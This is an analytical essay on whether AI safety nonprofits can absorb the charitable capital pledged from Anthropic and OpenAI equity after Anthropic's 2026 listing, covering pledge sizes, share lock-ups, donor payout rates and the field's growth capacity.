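# Whether AI safety work can absorb the capital expected from AI company equity

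## What would it mean for AI safety work to absorb this money?

AI safety work is technical research, evaluation, policy, advocacy and field-building aimed at reducing severe harm from advanced AI. Much of it happens in nonprofits, most of them small, and a handful of philanthropic funders provide most of their funding. Since 2025 the field has had to think about far larger sums, because people and institutions that own shares in the leading AI companies have promised a great deal of that wealth to charity.

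Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the largest source. Its valuation reached $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press (via KSL) put at $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to place 5% of its shares in a new Public Benefit Fund. These pledges and a programme that matches employees' gifts together cover roughly 20% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, or about $300 billion at the listing price.

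The other large holder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about 26% of it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair valued that stake at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025).

AI safety nonprofits are expected to receive about $1.85 billion in 2026, according to a table of funders kept by Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, though the table counts some grants twice. Nobody has promised all of the new wealth to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's initial $25 billion commitment covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", and Anthropic has named labour market disruption as one concern of its fund. Still, one per cent of the two holdings combined would be more than double the giving expected this year.

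More than half of the current giving runs through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff choose the grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up in 2011. Coefficient Giving also increasingly advises other donors, who accounted for over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

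### Capacity depends on the bar

The vocabulary for this problem goes back to GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009), in which the charity evaluator argued that a record of good, cheap results is not reason enough to donate. A donor also has to know whether more money will lead to more of the good programme. An organisation's room for more funding is the additional money it could use well in its next budget period. In *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019), GiveWell calculated this as a "funding gap", the total that a charity believes it can use effectively minus what GiveWell projects it will get from its regular donors.

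Absorptive capacity is the equivalent for a whole field, the amount it can spend in a given period while each added dollar still achieves enough to be worth giving. Funders define "enough" by setting a funding bar, the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which they will make a grant, and they can change it. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six around July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell for the year to $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own bar from 2,000 times to 1,000 on a different scale. A lower bar makes more existing projects eligible for funding, so an estimate of absorptive capacity means little unless it specifies a bar and a period.

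Suppose an organisation with 25 staff and a budget of $5 million a year tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It completes ten studies a year, or two per million dollars.

Suppose an AI safety organization's income doubles from $5 million to $10 million. It hires the applicants it narrowly turned down last year, buys more of the computing time it had been rationing, and produces eight more studies with the extra $5 million.

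At five times the old budget, $25 million, it needs team leaders and an operations department that it does not have, and its best researchers spend the spring interviewing. The further $15 million yields twelve studies, or 0.8 per million. A funder with a bar of one study per million should pay for the doubling and refuse the $15 million as a block. The average over the whole budget is 30 studies for $25 million, or 1.2 per million, so a funder who looked only at the average would wrongly approve all of it. *Room for more funding*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, warns that where returns diminish, past averages overstate what new money will do.

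With twenty times its budget, the organisation has $100 million and no plan for most of it. Animal Charity Evaluators makes the same point about charities in its own field, which can typically absorb some increase over their past income but may struggle to use more than a certain amount immediately and effectively. The director puts $75 million in the bank, which may be quite sensible. By the third year, with managers in post, the organisation might turn $25 million into 40 studies, and its room for more funding at the same standard would have grown from about $5 million to at least $20 million.

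The steps in this example are a simplification. According to the EA Forum's entry, Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2017 that returns generally diminish smoothly, so a curve of impact against funding is clearer than a "gap" that donors either have or haven't filled.

### Three different doubts

People who doubt that AI safety work can absorb the money may mean that the field cannot spend it at all, that each additional dollar will do less good, or that the money will do good only after a delay. These doubts are easy to confuse, and they call for different responses.

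The field could probably spend the money in the literal sense, since someone can always offer a bigger prize or rent more computers. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money to improve AI safety*, a November 2025 forum post, lists options of this kind, including bounties for AI systems that report their own or other systems' misbehaviour. Its author thought much better donation opportunities existed at the time, and meant the list for when donors had used those up.

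That is a claim that returns fall as funding grows. It seems very likely to be true, since funders who choose at all well take the best projects first, but it doesn't specify how steeply returns fall. Ten times the money at half the benefit per dollar would still produce five times the total benefit. A donor who accepts the claim has to decide how low a return to accept, and compare the weakest AI safety grant with the best use of the same money elsewhere.

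The obstacle may be delay, because organisations take time to build. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, the head of its AI safety grantmaking wrote that organisations need calendar time to expand, hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. GiveWell has faced a similar problem, and has rolled some donations over into later years rather than spend them on less cost-effective things. If delay is the problem, the answer is to fund managers, grantmakers and new organisations before the large sums arrive.

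How much a delay matters depends on when transformative AI comes, meaning AI powerful enough to remake economies and societies. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking thinks this may happen within the next few years, but is openly uncertain. If it does, money that the field can't use until 2032 may come too late to help, and absorbing it after a delay would be no better than not absorbing it at all. If transformative AI takes longer, the money could earn returns while the field grows, and much less would be lost by waiting.

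An exchange from May 2026 shows how different doubts about absorbing the money get confused with one another. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter found this baffling because he could immediately name five organisations that could each put an extra $10 million to good use. The grantmaker replied that an organisation may be trying to diversify its donors, may have uses for the money that do good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, may have gained room for more funding since its last review, or may be waiting in the queue. Nothing in the reply implies that the five organisations could not spend the money. Uses below the bar reflect falling returns, and the queue is a delay that a funder can shorten by hiring.

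### From a share to a finished piece of work

An Anthropic engineer who wants her shares to pay for AI safety research receives them as part of her pay, and they vest, or become fully hers, as she completes the required service. Before the listing, she could sell them only when the company arranged it. In the 2025 buyback, staff with two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*).

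A listing creates a public market for the shares, but insiders may not sell most of theirs, or in some cases give them away, until a lock-up period ends. For many Anthropic employees, the lock-up lasts until spring 2027, according to KSL. After that, the engineer can sell her shares and donate the cash, or donate the shares themselves. If she pledged shares under the equity match, Anthropic donates some of its own shares too.

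She may well put her gift into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives her the tax deduction immediately but sets no deadline for granting the money to charities, so it can stay there for years. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, says in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all early on, partly because they are busy. A foundation that already owns its shares, such as the OpenAI Foundation, doesn't have to wait for them to vest, but it still has to turn equity into cash and find people to decide on grants.

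The engineer can choose charities herself or rely on a grantmaker, a person who finds, assesses or creates projects for a funder and recommends how much to give. The time this stage takes varies widely. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation, while other organisations wait in the queue. Active grantmaking, in which the grantmaker identifies a missing project and recruits someone to start it, takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications.

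Once the grant arrives, the organisation has to advertise a post, choose someone and wait for them to leave another job, or order computing time and wait for delivery. The research then takes more time. Suppose the lock-up ends in April 2027, the engineer donates in June, a grantmaker recommends the grant in October, and the organisation fills the post by the following spring. A first result in early 2029, more than two years after the listing, would not be surprising.

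Any of these steps can be the slowest, but some only delay the money, while others limit how much can move each year. A lock-up holds back every share for some months and then releases the full amount. A grantmaking team that can handle only a certain number of cases a year limits the flow for as long as it stays that size, however much money is waiting. Delays add up along the chain, but the yearly flow can be no larger than the step with the least capacity allows. If that step is grantmaking, more generous donors will only add to the money waiting in accounts. If organisations cannot find managers, extra grantmakers will not help much either. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main thing that keeps it from scaling its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

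### The discussion up to the listing

The founders' pledge seems to have first surfaced in December 2024, in a passing remark in a long video. Manifund's conference talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) predicted that billions of dollars of Anthropic and OpenAI equity would soon be available for safety. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, which left the Foundation with its current stake.

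The argument over how to respond picked up in December 2025. On 4 December, Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio Detection, asked in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) whether other donors should give sooner. He expected a dollar to achieve much more in the next few months than in a few years, once the new donors had arrived. Six days later, *The funding conversation we left unfinished* reopened a 2022 debate about sudden wealth in the effective altruism movement. That debate had stopped when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in fraud. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the founders' pledge in writing. In early February, Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving urged organisations to prepare for press attention and invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money came.

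Sums that had looked speculative then grew quickly. In March Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. The company was valued at about four times that when it listed. By September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion in a year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $351 million in 2025, partly to prepare organisations for a wave of new donors. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, promising details of the fund's governance in the coming months, and went public on 19 November.

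## How much AI company equity could reach AI safety work, and when?

Almost all of the promised wealth is still in shares, and their dollar value can change a lot within a week, so it is easier to count the shares first and price them afterwards. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, and on 4 December 2026 they last traded at $126, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed, so the OpenAI Foundation's stake had no market price.

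Anthropic disclosed most of the details on its side in two documents: the 18 October post announcing the Public Benefit Fund, and its 26 October S-1, the registration document a US company files before selling shares to the public.

| Source | Size | Legal force | Earliest date | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 80% of 1.70 billion Anthropic shares, or $113 billion at $83 | Voluntary, and founders can withdraw | Up to 29% of their holdings by mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 | Causes the founders choose |
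| Employees' pledges | About 240 million shares (press estimate), or $20 billion at $83 | Depends on employees keeping their word | In stages from 19 November 2026, mostly from spring 2027 | Charitable causes the employee chooses |
| Equity match | Over 550 million shares, or $46 billion at $83 | Company obligation under existing pledges | Follows the employee's gift | Adds to the employee's gift |
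| Public Benefit Fund | Nearly 850 million shares, or $71 billion at $83 | Anthropic owns the fund, and its board decides on any further shares | No date announced | Nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people, but no lobbying or political giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI, or $130 billion in October 2025 | The Foundation already owns the shares | Already able to give | Health and AI resilience for the first $25 billion |

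Each of the seven founders holds between 241 and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The four fifths they have pledged comes to 1.36 billion shares, which is consistent with the Associated Press figure of $112 billion at the IPO price. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Because the stakes are nearly equal, the total would fall by about $16 billion if one founder revoked their pledge.

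About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the equity match, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share a newer employee pledges. A pledge of 1,000 shares from a longer-serving employee brings charity 4,000 shares, worth $332,000 at the IPO price. Anthropic said in its S-1 that it had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

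The employees' own part is less certain. TechCrunch estimated it at $23 billion with the shares at about $95, which implies roughly 240 million shares and an average match of 2.3:1. That is plausible because the average must fall between 1:1 and 3:1, but employees could have pledged anywhere from about 183 million shares, if every pledge earned 3:1, to 550 million, if every pledge earned 1:1.

Employees also gain votes by pledging equity to charity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Class E shares, which have no economic rights but carry votes on certain matters. Employees hold these shares almost entirely in proportion to the equity they have pledged. This gives them a reason to pledge early and generously, but it doesn't get the money to a working charity any sooner.

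The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that in October the plan to give the fund 5% of Anthropic's shares still needed stockholder approval, and that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. After the listing, UA.News described the shares as already in the fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) charity for flexibility and gave no timetable for distributions when it announced the plan. AI safety research could qualify for support, but so could cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. The ban on lobbying also prevents the fund from supporting some of the work AI safety groups do.

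The board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%. UA.News puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, which the price passed on 4 December. Two per cent is about 340 million shares, worth $43 billion at $126 a share, which is more than twenty times what AI safety nonprofits expect to receive in 2026. The board can decline to add anything. As of October, Anthropic had not explained how it would calculate the rise, so a single day above the threshold may not count.

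The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't depend on anyone else to donate them. Its stake was valued at $130 billion in October 2025. A later figure of about $220 billion, for spring 2026, implies that OpenAI was worth around $850 billion, but the figure is hard to check because the shares have no public market. According to Taylor, the Foundation will also receive more equity if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone.

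### What the $156 billion leaves out

After the listing, the press reported that Anthropic's IPO could send about $156 billion to charity. That total consists of $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the equity match, so it leaves out the founders' pledge. At the same share price of $95, the pledge is worth another $129 billion, which brings the sum to $285 billion.

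Anthropic said in its 18 October post that roughly 20% of its shares would go to public purposes. The four Anthropic rows in the table add up to about 3.0 billion shares. A fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion at the IPO price implies about 18 billion shares, including those the company still has to issue. The known pieces therefore make up about 17% of the company, or $249 billion at the IPO price, compared with $300 billion for a full 20%. Pledges made after 30 September and generous rounding could each explain part of the gap. The lower figure is safer for planning because it is based on a share count.

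### What the fall and the recovery did to each sum

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day 17% above the $83 IPO price (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). On 24 November they closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They fell as low as $73.85 the next day, then rallied for six sessions to a record high on 3 December (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*).

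| | Shares | At $73.85 (low of 25 November) | At $83 (IPO price) | At $126 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.36 billion | $101 billion | $113 billion | $172 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 0.24 billion | $18 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Equity match | 0.55 billion | $41 billion | $46 billion | $69 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $63 billion | $71 billion | $107 billion |
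| Total (before rounding) | 3.00 billion | $222 billion | $249 billion | $378 billion |

At its worst, the fall below the IPO price lowered every row of the table by 11%, which took about $12 billion off the founders' pledge. In the recovery between 25 November and 4 December, the pledge gained about $71 billion, roughly forty times the AI safety field's expected income for the year. Organisations can't rely on the pledge's current value for planning when it changes this much.

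The $126 price may not hold either, because it reflects expectations of a great deal of future growth. Even at about $83, the company was trading at roughly 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, according to The Straits Times. Analysts' price targets in early December ran from $90 to $181.90, which would put the founders' pledge between $123 billion and $248 billion. A crash would matter more than the differences between these targets, but even at a tenth of the IPO price, the four Anthropic sources would be worth about $25 billion, still a very large sum by the standards of AI safety. The bigger uncertainties are whether the holders will give, when, and to what.

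### When the holders can sell

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Staff, former staff and non-founder executives could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day of trading, and insiders could sell about 1.6 billion within 76 days of the prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Counting from 18 November, when Anthropic priced the offering, the next release is on 15 December and the 76th day is 2 February 2027. Up to 1.7 billion more shares can be sold after the 2026 annual results. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, 17 May, whichever is earlier. These figures are maximums, and many holders will keep their shares.

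An employee could sell 10% of her shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. That leaves 55%, which is consistent with a report carried by KSL that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

After these two openings she has to use a 10b5-1 plan, a written agreement that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. With a 60-day wait, someone who made her plan on 17 May would sell her first shares in mid-July.

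The founders' lock-up lasts longer, until Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027 or until 18 November 2027, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings earlier, from the first-quarter results or 17 May. That is about 490 million shares, worth $41 billion at the IPO price and $62 billion at $126 a share, and would cover a little over a third of what they have pledged. A founder could therefore make very large donations by early summer, but could not complete the pledge before the autumn.

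Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than 3.37 million shares to the IPO's underwriters a day after the debut, for over $280 million each. Each sold only about 1.4% of their holdings, and selling shares doesn't mean the proceeds will go to grants.

The market should be able to absorb the charitable shares without much trouble. In early December, about 244 million Anthropic shares traded on an average day. If the founders sold everything they have pledged and kept their sales to 5% of trading volume or less, they would need about 112 trading days, or a little over five months. Volume will probably fall as the excitement fades, and other insiders will be selling too, so the sales would take a year or two, which is still a short time for a programme of giving on this scale.

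Before the listing, very little of the charitable equity could be turned into cash. In the tender offer of March 2026, a sale that Anthropic arranged for its staff, employees reportedly sold about $5 billion of shares, with a limit of $10 million each, and directed their donor-advised funds to sell about $250 million more. This twentyfold difference is poor evidence that employees were stingy, because a cap stopped them from selling more through the funds, and most of the shares they had promised to the funds had not yet been transferred.

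### How much of it will go to AI safety?

An informal estimate from mid-2026 is that about 7% of Anthropic's value will fund good AI safety work. Its author divided the company's owners into three groups and guessed how much of each group's equity would go to safety work the author considers good, which is a narrower category than AI safety work as a whole.

In this estimate, founders own about 10% of the company and spend 17% of that well, which contributes 1.7 percentage points to the share of the company's equity that is spent well. Staff own about 25% and spend 14% of it well, which adds 3.5 points. Outside investors own about 66%. Philanthropists concerned with AI safety hold 5% of the outside investors' stake and spend 70% of their holdings well, which adds 2.3 points. The total is 7.5%, which the author lowered to 7%. That would be $105 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation.

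The author offered all of these as quick guesses and asked readers not to defer to them. The founders' ownership figure is about right, since the prospectus implies a little over 9%. The staff figure now looks too high. The 14% assumes that staff have pledged 65% of their equity, or about 16% of the whole company. Anthropic's October total of 20% includes 5 points for the Public Benefit Fund and about 7.5 for the founders, which leaves at most 7.5% of the company for employees' pledges and the match together. The share counts in the S-1 and the press put them nearer 4.5%. If about a fifth of the pledged shares goes to good AI safety work, as the estimate implies, the staff contribution drops from 3.5 points to between 1 and 1.6, and the total drops to a little over 5%.

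The other two terms are even more uncertain. Outsiders don't know what the founders will fund, and a few early investors could account for most of the third term. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL. Money from that stake may reach AI safety through a funder the field already relies on.

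| Part of the estimate | Mid-2026 guess | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% × 17% = 1.7% | 10% × 4% = 0.4% | 10% × 32% = 3.2% |
| Staff, with the match in the low and high cases | 25% × 14% = 3.5% | 4.5% × 10% = 0.45% | 7.5% × 40% = 3.0% |
| Investors | 66% × 5% × 70% = 2.3% | 66% × 2% × 70% = 0.9% | 66% × 5% × 70% = 2.3% |
| Public Benefit Fund | Announced later | 0% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |
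| Total | 7.5%, shaded to 7% | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| At $1.5 trillion | $105 billion | About $26 billion | $135 billion |

In the low case, the founders honour their pledges in full but give only 5% of the money to good AI safety work. In the high case, they give 40%. Both seem possible for people who run an AI company and say that AI could be catastrophic. A founder may think the most valuable safety research happens inside Anthropic and give her charitable money to other causes. Giving could also fall below the low case if some founders don't keep their pledges.

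None of this includes the OpenAI Foundation. If half of its $25 billion commitment went to AI resilience, that would be $12.5 billion. But Taylor defines resilience as both maximising AI's benefits and minimising its risks, so some of that money may go to work other than AI safety.

### How fast do the very rich give?

A total of $105 billion could be given away at almost any yearly rate. The best-known estimate of yearly giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She argued in a May 2026 essay that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Her upper estimate was $100 billion, according to Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026). Both figures cover all causes.

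Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, replied that he doubted even $50 billion a year would be given away, because the very rich typically give about 1.2% of their assets a year. Michael Kavate made a similar argument in *Inside Philanthropy*, writing that, as far as he could tell, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney were virtually the only major billionaires who had consistently spent 10% or more of their fortunes annually. Reaching Ransohoff's lower figure of $37 billion a year would require roughly that rate, since the Anthropic sources at the IPO price and the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its October 2025 value total about $380 billion.

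The founders hold about $141 billion of shares at the IPO price. At the base rate of 1.2% a year, they would give $1.7 billion a year across all causes, and if the share price stayed flat, they would need about 67 years to give away the 80% they pledged. They will either give much faster than billionaires typically do or miss their target by a wide margin, at least within the period when, on their own view of AI, the money would matter most.

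Most of the people behind the 1.2% figure have promised nothing so specific, which is some reason to expect more from the founders. Geneva Global, which advises philanthropists, agrees with Allardice because "humans are humans". Their view seems a fair starting point for the founders' personal fortunes. It's a worse guide to the other sources, because the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation are institutions with a stated purpose, and employees who put shares into a charitable account can no longer spend that money on themselves.

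Under the 7% estimate, good AI safety work would receive about $1.3 billion a year at a payout rate of 1.2%, somewhat less than the field already expects from all its funders in 2026. At a rate of 10%, it would receive $10.5 billion a year. Correcting the staff term lowers the stock to roughly $80 billion, and the annual amounts to about $1 billion and $8 billion. The payout rate therefore affects funding over the next few years more than the correction does, and there is much less evidence about it.

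### Other causes and idle accounts

Donated money may also go to causes other than AI safety. Global health and animal welfare charities are seeking donations from the same employees, and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work influences many donors in technology, calls the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, whose recipients need a mobile phone to receive transfers, has secured investment to supply more phones so that it can grow quickly. The US Treasury Secretary said that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Anthropic itself has given $50 million to the city of San Francisco, outside the Public Benefit Fund, and committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work.

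TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions point instead to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good. But many effective altruists would rather fund malaria nets or farmed chicken welfare than AI safety.

Much of the Anthropic employees' money may stay in donor-advised funds for a while. If all their pledges and matching shares went into such accounts, the accounts would hold about $66 billion at the IPO price. All of it would count as given to charity, but if the accounts paid out 5% a year, working charities would receive $3.3 billion annually, across all causes. Once the shares are in a fund, donors can't take them back, but they have no deadline for granting the money to charities.

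A rising share price also tempts donors to wait. A donor who sold on 25 November at the day's low would have raised 41% less than one who waited nine days. After a few experiences like that, waiting begins to look like good stewardship. The argument for selling early is that AI safety funders already depend heavily on Anthropic's success. They could spread the risk by holding other assets, and they might need the money most if Anthropic loses out to a less careful competitor.

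There is some reason to expect these donors to give sooner than earlier ones did. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks AI's "extreme peril" and great promise should make them feel more urgency, although he adds that few technology executives have ever managed to give away all their money. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic staff, expects this younger generation to give faster and says that people in AI are giving now. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but he can also see what goes through the accounts.

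More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Dagens PS. They have experience of giving, which most newly rich people lack. But they are few compared with a workforce of about 5,300, and their pledges cover income, while the money considered here depends almost entirely on what people do with their shares.

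The founders' behaviour will be easier to observe than the employees', since a filing disclosed Dario and Daniela Amodei's November sales within days. By 17 May 2027 each founder will be free to transfer about 70 million shares, worth nearly $9 billion at the 4 December price. A founder who intends to give away 80% in time to affect how AI turns out has little reason to delay a large gift past that date.

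## How fast would AI safety spending have to grow?

In the informal post behind the 7% estimate, the author also expected philanthropists to give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, $1.2 billion of it through Coefficient Giving and $400 million from other donors. The author thought this total had recently been growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the source of the $1.85 billion total, supports the $1.6 billion figure. Its $250 million entry for the OpenAI Foundation is little more than a guess, because the Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. The other funders' entries total $1.6 billion. Manifund splits this sum differently, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $600 million from others. But Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security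 and field-building alone, a list that doesn't mention policy work, so $1.2 billion for all its AI safety giving is also plausible.

The evidence supports the growth rate less well. Manifund's entries for 2025 add up to about $570 million, so excluding the OpenAI Foundation, giving will have grown about 2.8 times in a year. This exaggerates the rise a little, because two funders with figures for 2026 have none for 2025. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments in 2025, from $168 million to $351 million, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

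Other funders have grown more slowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, organised grants of $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Its grants grew by an average factor of about 1.25 a year. A factor of 1.6 a year may be fair for the field over a longer period, but it's too low for the past two years.

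All of these numbers are rough. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) doubled a half-year figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, to get about $354 million for 2026. By November, Manifund was using $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials.

Funders also commit money before organisations spend it. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If both grants count in full towards 2026, they add $138 million to that year's commitments but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. Organisations' spending has therefore probably risen less steeply than funders' commitments.

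Even so, the field has never handled this much money. *Announcing Trace* reports that, as of August 2026, Manifund's grants database listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003. Spending $5 billion in a single year would be nearly twice that total.

### People and money outside the count

About 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees make one) work on AI safety, according to the best available count, from September 2025. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had counted 400 in 2022, so the field grew about 40% a year. The number of technical staff grew more slowly, by about 21% a year on the author's fitted curve. Extending the trend to 2026 gives about 1,400 people in total.

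A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, thinks 1,400 is too low because the count includes too few staff at AI companies and misses academics whose research bears on AI safety. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley reported about 18 technical staff there, compared with 10 in the count, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The count also overcounts in places, listing 25 people at one Cambridge centre although a member of its staff said perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The omissions look larger than the overcounts, but the grantmaker had no better number.

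Roughly a fifth of the people in the 2025 count work for leading AI companies or for governments, which pay them from their own budgets. The $1.6 billion leaves those budgets out. It also leaves out political donations, which some donors consider a better use of money than nonprofits, and most investment in companies that sell safety research or tools. Manifund lists several further sources that it does not add to its total:

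- Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, to research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpreting and controlling AI systems.
- The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also makes grants, gave about $7 million in 2025.

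Dividing $1.6 billion by 1,400 people gives more than $1.1 million per person, far more than most of these jobs can cost. Staff missing from the count, multi-year grants and computing costs must explain some of the gap. Coefficient Giving has also been encouraging organisations to budget more for computing and salaries. Funding has been growing faster than headcount.

### What $100 billion means at three payout rates

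Suppose donors set aside $100 billion of the new wealth for AI safety, roughly what the 7% estimate implies at the listing price, and existing funders keep giving $1.6 billion a year. If the new donors pay out 1.2% a year, the usual rate for the very rich, they add $1.2 billion a year. At 5% they add $5 billion, and at 20%, $20 billion.

At its ordinary rate of growth, the field would take ln(new total ÷ $1.6 billion) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor) years to reach the new total, where ln is the natural logarithm. At a 5% payout, the new total is $6.6 billion, or 4.1 times the baseline. If spending grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, reaching that total takes 1.417 ÷ 0.470, or 3.0 years.

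| Payout rate | New yearly total | Multiple of 2026 | Years at 1.21 times a year | Years at 1.6 times | Years at 2.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $2.8 billion | 1.75 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5% | $6.6 billion | 4.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 20% | $21.6 billion | 13.5 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The slowest rate in the table is that of technical headcount, and the fastest is that of giving in 2026.

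At a payout rate of 1.2%, the field would have little trouble absorbing the new money, which equals a little over a year of ordinary growth. The field grew by more than that in 2026. At 20%, it would have to grow to more than thirteen times its present size. If it could grow only as fast as its technical staff has, it would reach that size around 2040. The payout rate depends far more on donors' habits than on anything AI safety organisations do.

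The money may also come sooner than the middle column shows. Anthropic's founders will be free to give all of their pledged shares by mid-November 2027, so 2028 could be the first full year of large gifts. To reach the new total by then, spending would have to multiply each year by about 1.3 in the 1.2% case, 2.0 in the 5% case and 3.7 in the 20% case. Doubling two years in a row would be slower growth than in 2026.

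This assumes that existing funders' giving stays flat. If it also grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, it would reach $6.6 billion in 2029, and another $5 billion from new donors would bring the total to $11.6 billion. Spending would then have to nearly double every year from 2026 to 2029.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model of the same problem and reaches a more pessimistic answer. In its main scenario, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in 2028 and can't absorb the full amount until 2033. By then, about $20 billion has accumulated unspent or gone elsewhere.

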